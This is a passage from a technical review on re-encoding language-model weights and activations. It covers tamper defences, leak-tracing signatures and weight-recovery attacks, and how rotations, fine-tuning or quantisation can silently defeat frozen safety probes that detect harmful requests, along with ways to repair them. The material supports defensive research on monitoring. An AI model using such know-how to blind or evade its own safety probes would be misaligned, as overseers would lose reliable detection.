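In practice, computers round numbers, so the outputs differ very slightly. Fernandez and colleagues compared re-encoded Llama models with the original and found that a single type of change altered about 0.2% of predicted tokens, while all types together altered 1.77%. These differences might occasionally make a borderline attack fail, but nobody could rely on them as a defence.

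Someone who sees only the outputs can't work out which re-encoding a copy has. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that a rotation of the hidden state cancels in the next layer, so outside queries can't recover the exact coordinates. But an attacker who only sends prompts has no use for the coordinates.

Re-encoding hinders attacks that rely on the specific coordinates of the original model's weights or activations, such as a prepared edit to particular weights or a decoder trained on the original activations. It can also break a developer's frozen probe, which relies on those coordinates too. It doesn't stop theft, because the thief still gets a working model that they can run or fine-tune.

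### Tampering with a stored model

A model file may pass through cloud storage, shared repositories and update systems before it reaches a device. Someone who alters the file along the way can damage the model without touching its inputs. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) proposes a defence called PARDEF against attackers who flip a few well-chosen bits, alter several whole channels (the groups of weights that each produce one feature), or change a large share of the weights slightly.

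PARDEF first re-encodes the model. For a layer with weights W, it computes

W̃ = P W Q⁻¹

where P and Q each combine a secret reordering with secret positive scaling factors. The next layer's Q is the same as this layer's P, so the changes cancel. Layers whose outputs the model adds together get the same reordering, and the model's first input and last output keep their original order. Where the activation function doesn't allow scaling, PARDEF only reorders.

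The second component rounds the weights to 8 bits and stores them with an error-correcting code, so that when the device loads the file, it can repair some changes and detect most of the others. The third component runs the model several times with a little random noise in its weights and averages the results. If the model's confidence is low, the component runs it more times and takes a vote.

The developer can create a separate key for each device. The key is small, from tens of kilobytes to under a megabyte for the models tested. Ideally it stays in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the processor that other software can't read. Duan and colleagues describe weaker options, such as a separate security module or a chip that releases the key only if the device started with approved software. These weaker options protect against someone who obtains the file, but not against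 someone who controls the machine while it uses the key. On a device with no protected storage, the re-encoding keeps nothing secret, and only the other two components help.

To replace a key, the protected environment uses the old key to restore the original order and scale. It then draws a new key, re-encodes the model and reapplies the error-correcting code, all without retraining. Each file also carries a version tag so that devices can reject files encoded with an outdated key. The re-encoded model runs without the key and with no extra computation per query, so only people who must recover the original coordinates need the key.

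Duan and colleagues removed each component in turn from a small image classifier to find out what it contributes. The figures are the share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it, so lower is better.

| Components in use | Flipped bits | Altered channels | Small changes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22.1% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| No re-encoding | 39.8% | 67.6% | 33.4% |
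| No error-correcting code | 68.9% | 34.1% | 29.6% |
| No noisy runs | 41.2% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Re-encoding only | 74.9% | 46.7% | 53.4% |

The error-correcting code helps most against flipped bits, and the noisy runs help most against small changes throughout the model. Re-encoding helps most against altered channels. Adding it lowered that attack's success by 40 to 49 percentage points, depending on which other components were present. Against the other two attacks, it lowered success by 8 to 18 points.

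It is hard to see why re-encoding should help this much. Duan and colleagues let the attacker inspect the deployed weights and calculate which ones matter most. If the defender has only reordered the channels, the sensitive weights are just in new positions, and the same calculation will find them. The attacker can then do the same damage to the reordered copy as to the original with the same number of bit flips. Scaling could make a difference, because it changes how much a small error in a stored weight matters, but the experiments don't separate the effects of scaling and reordering.

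Re-encoding should help more clearly against an attacker who prepares an edit on one device's copy and applies it unchanged to another's. That is the best argument for giving every device its own key, but Duan and colleagues didn't test this attack.

Duan and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to all of PARDEF's components at once. When altering channels, these attackers succeeded 49% to 70% of the time, compared with 80% to 93% for an adaptive attack on unprotected models. PARDEF is also much weaker if the attacker changes the weights in memory after the device has loaded the file. With 75 flipped bits, attacks succeeded 44% to 49% of the time before loading and 68% to 75% afterward. They treat tampering in memory as a hardware problem.

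A device with protected storage has a simpler defence against tampering before loading. It can keep a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and refuse to load a file that doesn't match. Unlike PARDEF's code, a hash can't repair anything, but it would catch all three kinds of tampering and leave the model's internal coordinates unchanged.

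All of PARDEF's tests used image models, the largest with about 22 million parameters. It may well be possible to re-encode a large language model in the same way, but how much protection this would give is unknown.

### Tracing a leaked copy

Re-encoding is more convincing as a way to find out who leaked a model. Fernandez and colleagues consider a developer who gives the weights to many customers and later finds an unauthorized copy circulating. If the developer had re-encoded each customer's copy differently, the encoding would serve as a hidden signature that identifies whose copy leaked.

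For each block of the network, the developer prepares a list of 256 reorderings and picks one according to the customer's number, so each choice stores one byte. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so two choices per layer give a 64-byte signature. To read the signature from a leaked copy, the developer applies all 256 reorderings to each block of the original model and checks which result is closest to the leaked block.

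The signature survives ordinary changes to the model because these adjust the weights without moving them around. Fernandez and colleagues recovered every byte after setting half the weights to zero and after fine-tuning, though they tested fine-tuning on only one model. When they rounded the weights to 3 bits, a quick search of part of each matrix recovered 72% of the bytes, and a full search taking about 20 minutes recovered all of them. The probability of even 8 of the 64 bytes matching by chance is about 1 in 100 million.

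Adding the signature took 3.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion, on ordinary processors. The developer keeps the original model and the list of signatures, so it can put any customer's copy back into its original order.

However, a customer who knows the method can easily reorder the neurons again without harming the model. The developer could still show that the copy was unauthorised, but not who had leaked it. Combining several kinds of re-encoding makes removal harder, although a skilled attacker could defeat them all. The method works well against careless leakers and people who don't know it exists.

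### Scrambling activations while the model runs

PARDEF and the signatures build the re-encoding into the weights, so it adds no computation while the model runs. Other schemes transform the activations during use, which can require a lot of computation.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles a model's activations to control who can use it. Just before the output layer, a piece of code called a hook reorders the numbers in the activation, flips some of their signs and reflects the result several times. The scrambling is different for every request, but with the right key it cancels out and the model answers normally.

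Khan tested this on two language models with about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 31 with the key and 1.25 million without one. The right key for a task produced suitable answers in at least 91% of cases, while a wrong key did so in at most 10%. The hook slowed the models by about 40%, from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second for the larger one, though Khan expects better-optimised code to reduce the slowdown. The usefulness tests used only 20 examples per task.

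The scheme may not add much to an ordinary access check. The server normally returns a fixed refusal to any request without a valid key, before the model generates anything. Scrambling matters only if someone gets past that check while the hook is still running. Khan assumes nobody can bypass the hook, but an intruder who controls the server might be able to remove it.

A related idea is for systems in which a client's machine runs the first layers and a remote server runs the rest. The client can rotate the activations with a secret matrix before sending them over the network, and the server uses the same matrix to rotate them back. Politis and Pappas (2026) reviewed experiments on such a scheme in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. The rotation offers some protection against someone who taps the network, but none against someone who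 breaks into the server, because the restored activations are in the server's memory.

The protection on the network is limited too, since rotation preserves the lengths of activations and the angles between them. A decoder using only intercepted activations recovered 3.7% of tokens on average and 5.7% in the worst session. In a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers, an attacker who also had between about 260 and 620 matching pairs of original and rotated activations could recover half the tokens. The number of pairs needed depended on how deep in the network the split was.

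The operator can change the matrix often to make such pairs less useful. Changing it once per session added very little delay. In a separate test on a model with 12 billion parameters, changing it every 16 tokens reduced the speed from 7.6 to 2.8 tokens per second. The changes caused only part of this slowdown, because a control run that never changed the matrix also slowed to about 6.3 tokens per second. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies changing transformations to a different problem, in which several parties train and run a model together without anyone assembling the full weights.

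### A secret permutation may not stay useful

Defenders of these schemes often cite the number of possible permutations. A layer with 64 channels can be ordered in more than 10⁸⁹ ways, far too many to try. Duan and colleagues give this figure for PARDEF, but they explicitly don't claim cryptographic secrecy, and they warn that statistics stored with the model may reveal rough groups of channels. An attacker who also has the original weights, which anyone can get if the model is openly published, could try to match the channels directly.

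*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a huge number of permutations can give false confidence. It studies systems in which a client and a server run a model together, using cryptography to hide the client's text from the server and the server's weights from the client. Some calculations are very slow under encryption, so some systems let the client do them on unencrypted activations. To protect the weights, the server first shuffles the numbers in each activation, using a new order every time.

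Li and colleagues nevertheless recovered close approximations of the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, at an estimated cost of under one dollar in queries for each. They didn't have to guess a permutation, because shuffling changes each number's position but not its value, and the values were enough to line up activations from different runs.

The recovered weights were still in an unknown order, but this didn't hinder the attacker because a consistently reordered network computes the same function. The copies were noticeably worse than the originals at first, with GPT-2's perplexity rising from 21 to 48, but at most six minutes of further training brought it back to 21.

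The attack becomes less accurate as models grow. It also depends on seeing many shuffled activations, so it doesn't directly break PARDEF, where the attacker sees one re-encoded set of weights. But the number of permutations only measures how hard it is to guess the right one, and a thief who just wants a working model doesn't need to guess it.

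## Does changing the coordinates of the activations defeat a probe?

Rotating a model's residual stream defeats a frozen probe, but anyone who has the key can repair the probe exactly with one multiplication. Anyone who can run the same prompts on both copies can work out the rotation for themselves. A rotation therefore keeps out only people who have neither the key nor access to both copies, and many of them couldn't have used a probe anyway.

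Most re-encodings don't affect the usual kind of probe, which reads the residual stream. If an engineer reorders a layer's hidden neurons or attention heads, the layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream, so the probe gives the same score. The probe fails only if the engineer changes the coordinates of the residual stream itself. In a standard transformer, that means rotating it, which here includes reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs.

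### A probe before and after a rotation

Suppose each activation in a model consists of two numbers, and a probe with weights w = (1, 0) flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. The probe has no constant or sigmoid, to keep the arithmetic short. A harmless prompt produces the activation (0.2, 0.9) and a harmful one produces (0.9, 0.1). The probe uses only the first number, so the prompts score 0.2 and 0.9, and it flags only the harmful one.

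An engineer now rotates the activations by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (u, v) to (−v, u), and adjusts the other weights so that the model's answers stay the same. The harmless activation becomes (−0.9, 0.2) and the harmful one (−0.1, 0.9). The old probe scores them −0.9 and −0.1, so it flags neither. If the engineer rotates the probe as well, its weights become (0, 1) and the scores are 0.2 and 0.9 again.

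| Activations | Probe | Harmless score | Harmful score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | Harmful prompt |
| Rotated anticlockwise | Original | −0.9 | −0.1 | Nothing |
| Rotated clockwise | Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | Harmless prompt |
| Rotated either way | Rotated the same way | 0.2 | 0.9 | Harmful prompt |

After the anticlockwise rotation, the harmful prompt happens to still score higher than the harmless one, so the AUC is still 1 and the old probe would work again with a lower threshold. After a clockwise rotation, the AUC is 0 and the probe flags the wrong prompt.

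Rotating the probe works for any rotation R and any activation h, because

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

The dot product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Applying the same rotation to the probe's direction and the activations therefore leaves every score unchanged, so the threshold, false-positive rate and AUC also stay the same.

A similar rule covers changes that stretch the activations. If the engineer multiplies the first number by 10, the probe's first weight has to be divided by 10 to keep the score the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general rule for vectors that, like a probe's weights, turn an activation into a score. If the engineer multiplies the activations by a matrix M, they have to multiply the vector by the inverse transpose of M. For a rotation, the inverse transpose is the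 rotation itself.

In a real model, an unrepaired probe has almost no chance of pointing in the right direction. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers. A random rotation makes the probe's correct direction random in that space, and two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The squares of the 4,096 numbers in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a typical number is about 1/64, or 0.016. The cosine of the angle between the old and new probe directions is also about that size. The angle is within two degrees of a right angle about 97% of the time, so the old probe measures something essentially unrelated to harmful requests.

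### Four ways to repair the probe

| Repair | What it needs | Work for each variant |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the probe | The key | One multiplication of the probe by a matrix |
| Estimate the rotation, then rotate the probe | Activations from both copies on the same prompts, without labels | A few thousand pairs of activations |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled prompts and the variant's activations | Running every labelled prompt and fitting again |
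| Use coordinates that rotation doesn't change | A probe trained on such coordinates from the start, and the variant's activations | Running a few hundred unlabelled prompts |

A developer who has the key can repair a probe with very little compute. Multiplying the probe by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token. The developer does this once for each probe and variant, which is practical even for thousands of variants, and the repaired probe then runs at its usual speed.

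Retraining the probe takes the most work of the repairs, though less than building the first probe. A re-encoded copy gives the same answers as the original, so the old labels still apply. But retraining requires the labelled prompts, which an outside auditor may well not have.

Retraining on rotated activations often reproduces the rotated probe, Rw. A common training method penalises the length of the weight vector to prevent overfitting, and rotation doesn't change length, so the best probe for the rotated activations is exactly Rw. The match is no longer exact if the team first rescales each coordinate by how much it varies, because rotation changes the coordinates and how much each one varies.

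### Working out the rotation from paired activations

Someone without the key can recover it by *orthogonal Procrustes*, a method that Schönemann published in 1966. *Rotate2Think* (2026), a paper that uses rotations to improve language models' reasoning, sets out the steps. The auditor runs the same prompts on both copies and collects the reference model's activations as the rows of a matrix A and the variant's as the rows of a matrix B. They then compute

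M = BᵀA = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The first line uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The second line drops the stretch, Σ, and keeps the rotations.

In the two-number example, the rows for the harmless and harmful prompts are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) in A, and (−0.9, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.9) in B. M has the rows (−0.27, −0.82) and (0.85, 0.27). Removing the stretch leaves the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the auditor recovers exactly the 90-degree rotation without needing to know which prompt was harmful.

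The prompts must match, however. When Duan fitted the map to shuffled pairs in tests on fine-tuned models, the probes performed much worse.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that k pairs are enough to fix a rotation in k dimensions, provided the activations point in k independent directions. They study models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, but the algebra also applies to a rotated copy. Llama-3.1-8B would need 4,096 pairs, which a few dozen long prompts could supply because every token produces an activation. *Rotate2Think* first subtracts each copy's average activation, which raises the minimum by one pair, but an exact rotation doesn't need this step.

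Counting pairs can be misleading, because activations from similar prompts may hardly vary in most directions. *ROSETTA* (2026) shows that if activations have K numbers but vary substantially in only r directions, the data determine r(2K − r − 1)/2 of the rotation's K(K − 1)/2 adjustable quantities. On three datasets with K = 128, the data determined only 3.1%, 9.2% and 15.1% of these quantities. The method still returns a complete rotation, including the part the data don't determine.

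Whether this affects a probe depends on the probe's direction. If an auditor realigns a variant using only prompts about recipes and holiday plans, the estimate may be poor in the directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A varied set of prompts that includes some suspicious ones is safer. A partial estimate of the rotation can also be enough for an attacker. In the split-model experiments that Politis and Pappas reviewed, recovering half the tokens took far fewer pairs than recovering the full rotation.

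*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three conditions for using Procrustes: both models' activations must be the same size, a rotation must relate them, and someone must know which activations correspond. A re-encoded copy meets the first two by construction, and running the same prompts on both copies shows which activations correspond.

A rotation can align the activations of even separately trained models fairly well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained on different languages. Searching for the matching item in another model's activations succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation. A more flexible map that could also stretch the activations reproduced them with less error (0.439 against 0.689) but found the match less often. An auditor who picks the map with the smallest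 error may therefore not get the one that works best.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation also transfers directions that change a model's behavior. For each word, they found the direction in the activations that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer directions for 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the effect of directions transferred with the best unrestricted linear map.

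The two models don't need activations of the same size if the map can stretch as well as rotate. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps on unlabelled text. A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on the mapped activations of a 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model. Directions that make a model answer in another language transferred well for some languages but poorly for others.

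These results are useful when a developer has both re-encoded a copy and changed its behaviour, so no rotation fits exactly. If the copy has only been re-encoded, a rotation should fit exactly, apart from rounding.

### Matching reordered neurons

Some tools use individual neurons instead of the residual stream, and these break when an engineer reorders the neurons. An auditor can easily repair them by matching neurons between the two versions, because a neuron's response to a given prompt doesn't depend on its position. Suppose neuron 5 in the reference model produces 0.1, 2.3 and 0 on three prompts, and neuron 812 in the variant produces the same values. They are almost certainly the same neuron. If the engineer has also multiplied it by 10, it produces 1, 23 and 0, and the proportions still match. With enough prompts, an auditor can match every neuron that ever responds.

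This method requires running the reference model. An auditor who has only a written catalogue of its neurons might still be able to match them, if the neurons have jobs that people can recognise and describe. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they often do, though many researchers used to doubt it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a transformer's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the choice of thresholds.

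*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An ordinary description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John, so a catalogue should probably record what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them.

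Matching neurons by description might narrow the search to a dozen candidates, but the auditor would still need to test their responses. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and matching requires telling similar neurons apart. Cammarata reports that as image networks grow, a neuron for cars in general is replaced by many neurons for specific kinds of car.

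Larger models also need larger catalogues. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell with model size. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

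Once an auditor has matched the neurons, they only have to update the position numbers in tools that use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find hidden behaviour. If someone had reordered the fine-tuned model's neurons, an auditor would have to restore the original order before making this comparison.

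### Coordinates that rotation doesn't change

The remaining repair avoids the problem by describing each activation in terms of other activations. The developer picks a fixed set of *anchor* prompts and, for each new input, measures the angle between the input's activation and each anchor's activation. The developer then trains the probe on this list of angles, called a *relative representation*, instead of on the activation.

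A rotation turns the input's activation and the anchors' activations together, so the angles between them don't change. In the two-number example, suppose the harmful prompt is an anchor. The angle between its activation, (0.9, 0.1), and the harmless prompt's, (0.2, 0.9), is about 71 degrees, and it is still 71 degrees after the 90-degree rotation. Multiplying both numbers by 10 doesn't change the angle either. But multiplying only the first number by 10 gives (9, 0.1) and (2, 0.9), which are about 24 degrees apart. Murphy and Brostow state that the angles between the vectors they compare stay the same only if the change is a rotation, possibly combined with equal scaling in every direction.

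An exact re-encoding of the residual stream in a standard transformer meets this condition, because unequal scaling would change the result of normalisation. A developer could scale the coordinates unequally and add matrices that undo the scaling before each normalisation, but that would change the architecture and slow the model down.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos used this method for a harder problem than re-encoding. They trained a probe on one language model, froze it, and applied it to models that other companies had trained separately. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't need to match layers between models. Rotating the activations preserves these angles too, even if each layer is rotated differently.

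The main tests used six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a separate group of four for mathematics. Each probe had to predict which answer to a trivia question the model would choose, which answer was correct, whether a safety classifier would label the model's response unsafe, or whether the model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. There were 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. To move a probe to a new model, Bakker and Louizos only had to run the anchors through that model once, without labels. If several models had a suitable probe, they chose the probe that had worked best on the other models in the group, again without labels from the new model.

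The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so 50 is guessing. The trivia rows are for questions with two possible answers.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (TruthfulQA) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Correct answer (MMLU) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer (SciQ) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
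| Unsafe response (BeaverTails) | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe response (Toxic-chat) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct maths solution | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Replacing thousands of numbers with a few hundred angles reduced the probes' performance only slightly on the same model, and improved it for maths. After the move to another model, the probes kept on average 99.1% of their AUC above chance for predicting the model's own trivia answer, 90.7% for the correct answer, 88.1% for maths and 85.0% for safety. The transfer clearly depended on the angles, since ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, even though the two models have activations of the same size and the same number of layers.

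TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the main exception among the trivia tasks. When the best source model was not chosen, the average AUC fell from 89.1 to 72.5. Most of the loss came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which probes from every other model performed close to chance. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, so the information was present but arranged differently. The same happened when Bakker and Louizos transferred maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The transferred probes scored about 52, while probes trained on GPT-OSS scored over 78.

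The safety results are also weaker than the averages suggest. At a false-positive rate of 10%, which is already far too high for a busy service, transferred probes lost more of their detections than the AUCs suggest. On Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, two models outside the original group, the BeaverTails scores fell to 63.0 and 57.5. Both scores are very uncertain because the models gave few unsafe responses.

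A copy that has only been re-encoded should show none of these losses, because all its angles are the same as the reference model's. A developer who wants to re-encode every variant could train angle probes from the start and run 300 to 600 anchor prompts on each variant, which is at most 600,000 short runs for 1,000 variants. This may be worthwhile if the people running the probes shouldn't have the keys. Otherwise, rotating an ordinary probe takes less computation and adds no work for each input.

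### Does a repair for auditors also help attackers?

An auditor and an attacker with the same two sets of activations can realign a copy equally well, since Procrustes gives both the same rotation. Re-encoding therefore can't hinder attackers without also hindering auditors when both have identical access, but their access usually differs.

An attacker who has the weights of both the reference model and the variant is in the strongest position, because they can recover the rotation without running any prompts. Each model has a table that maps every token to a vector, and the variant's table is a rotated copy of the original's. The tables contain tens of thousands of tokens, which gives the attacker more than enough pairs of vectors to compute the rotation. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which proposes secret rotations to hide a user's text from the server that runs the model, treats aligning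 the weights as an attacker's natural next step. If a model's weights are published, rotating its residual stream therefore hides very little from anyone who obtains the variant's weights.

Reordering neurons doesn't help much more. *CENTAUR* (2024) reports two failed attempts to recover a secret ordering of 768 numbers, but an attacker who can run the same prompts on an unshuffled copy can recover the order by matching the responses. Li and colleagues recovered the order without an unshuffled copy, using a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the size of the model's widest layer. *LLA* points out that a few neurons matter far more than the rest, so an attacker who puts only those in the right order has an approximately correct model. *LLA* therefore adds a rotation that spreads their influence over many coordinates.

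Auditors have an advantage over thieves when the developer keeps the reference model private. An auditor can align a variant with the reference model on the developer's premises, while someone who steals one variant has nothing to align it with. But a thief with two variants can align them with each other and adapt an edit or decoder made for one to work on the other.

An auditor chooses the prompts and so knows which activations each one produced, but an attacker who taps a network connection may see only the rotated activations. It is uncertain how much not knowing the prompts would hinder the attacker. Balestriero and LeCun prove that averages and correlations can't reveal the rotation if the activations vary equally in every direction. Ordinary activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an attacker who has the reference model could start by lining up the directions in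 which each copy's activations vary most.

More detailed patterns can reveal a rotation too. Balestriero and LeCun used them to align an image model with a text model without any paired examples. The result put the right category, out of 100, among its top five guesses for 64% of images. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors matched across two separately trained models and recovered 20.7% of the matches from the distances between anchors alone, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this partly wrong matching kept more than 90% of their original AUC. A re-encoded copy has the same distances as the original, so matching should be much easier if the attacker can get activations for the same prompts.

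Ordinary customers see only the model's text, so a rotation makes no difference to them.

The key is the most useful difference, because the developer can give it to an auditor and to nobody else. The auditor can check it by running a few prompts on both copies and seeing whether the key turns one set of activations into the other. A developer who doesn't want to reveal the whole key can share only the rotated probe, which reveals very little of the key because it contains 4,096 numbers, while the full rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters. The auditor can test the rotated probe on labelled prompts but still needs the variant's activations, which protected hardware might provide without exposing the weights.

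## Do probes still work after each copy is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning often weakens a frozen probe, but quantisation rarely does. The fine-tuned copy usually still contains the information the probe was trained to detect, so a developer with access to both models can often repair the probe without labelling new prompts. However, a change to the model can multiply a probe's false alarms by fifteen while barely changing its AUC, and an operator who checks only AUC won't notice.

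### Which changes break a frozen probe?

Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then changed the models in twelve ways. Five of the changes were forms of quantisation. Six used LoRA. Duan trained one adapter to follow general instructions, one to refuse harmful requests and one to remove personal information from text, then tested each adapter both loaded at run time and merged into the weights. The twelfth was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

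The four kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained it five times on different subsets of the data. All combinations would make 2,880 tests, but three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

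Duan counted a "big drop" if a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05, and a failure if it ended below 0.70.

| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
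| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantised models, 1.9% of tests showed a big drop and none failed. Loading an adapter at run time did almost exactly the same damage as merging it, so the new weights cause the damage, not the way the operator serves them. With a run-time adapter, the operator could switch the adapter off and run the probe on the reference model. But the operator would have to process every prompt twice, and the probe would miss anything that only the fine-tuned model computes.

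Even quantisation, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, changes its internals a little. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a small Qwen model. Simulated 8-bit quantisation rotated this direction by less than one degree, and 4-bit quantisation rotated it by about 15. Sampling noise doesn't explain the 4-bit rotation, since estimates from separate halves of the prompts differed by only about 11 degrees within the 4-bit model.

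A probe that still works after quantisation also doesn't prove that the model behaves as safely as before. Varshney cites a study by Kadadekar, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits while output quality held up. A probe may still detect harmful requests that the compressed model has become more likely to answer.

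The type of probe mattered nearly as much as the type of change. These figures cover all twelve changes:

| What the probe looks for | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

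Privacy probes were the most fragile, though the failure column makes the difference look larger than it was. They started at 0.85, so a fall of 0.15 took them to the limit of 0.70, while a refusal probe could lose almost twice as much and still pass. Some of the fine-tuning also retrained the models on how to handle personal information, which is what these probes read. Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as whether a text contains someone's phone number, may depend on low-variance activation directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs.

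Training a model to refuse barely disturbed the refusal probes, so an operator can't tell which probes are at risk just from what a customer trained the model to do.

### How can a direction rotate while its probe keeps working?

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on four open base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's larger model R1. The other was the original developer's chat version.

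The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. One safe prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?" For each model, Tsatsos also measured the *safety direction*, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe prompts.

| Base model | Reasoning model: rotation | Change in AUC | Chat model: rotation | Change in AUC |
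|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

A 35-degree rotation of the safety direction may barely affect a probe's performance. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, that a probe uses only the first, and that the average unsafe activation differs from the average safe one by (2, 0). Fine-tuning changes this difference to (2, 1.15). The safety direction has turned by about 30 degrees, but the first number still differs by 2, so the old probe separates the prompts as well as before. A new probe could also use the second number and do a bit better. This fits the measurements, in which a probe trained on each of the eight successors scored higher than the original probe had on the base model.

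Even when the rotation does cost the probe some separation, AUC falls slowly. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the activations are spread equally in all directions, a probe that is off by an angle θ reduces the distance to d × cos θ. Suppose the best probe for a variant has an AUC of 0.93, so d is 2.09. For an old probe that is off by 30 degrees, the distance is 87% of that, or 1.81, and the AUC is 0.90.

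On the four reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available distance, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes, though four models is a small sample.

The same formula explains why a randomly rotated copy, where the angle is close to 90 degrees, leaves a frozen probe with almost nothing.

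It also gives a sense of how much fine-tuning degraded Duan's privacy probes. In the tests where Duan later tried repairs, fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, from about 0.855. Rotation alone would have to reach roughly 57 degrees to cause that drop, well above any angle Tsatsos measured. This comparison is rough because Duan didn't measure angles.

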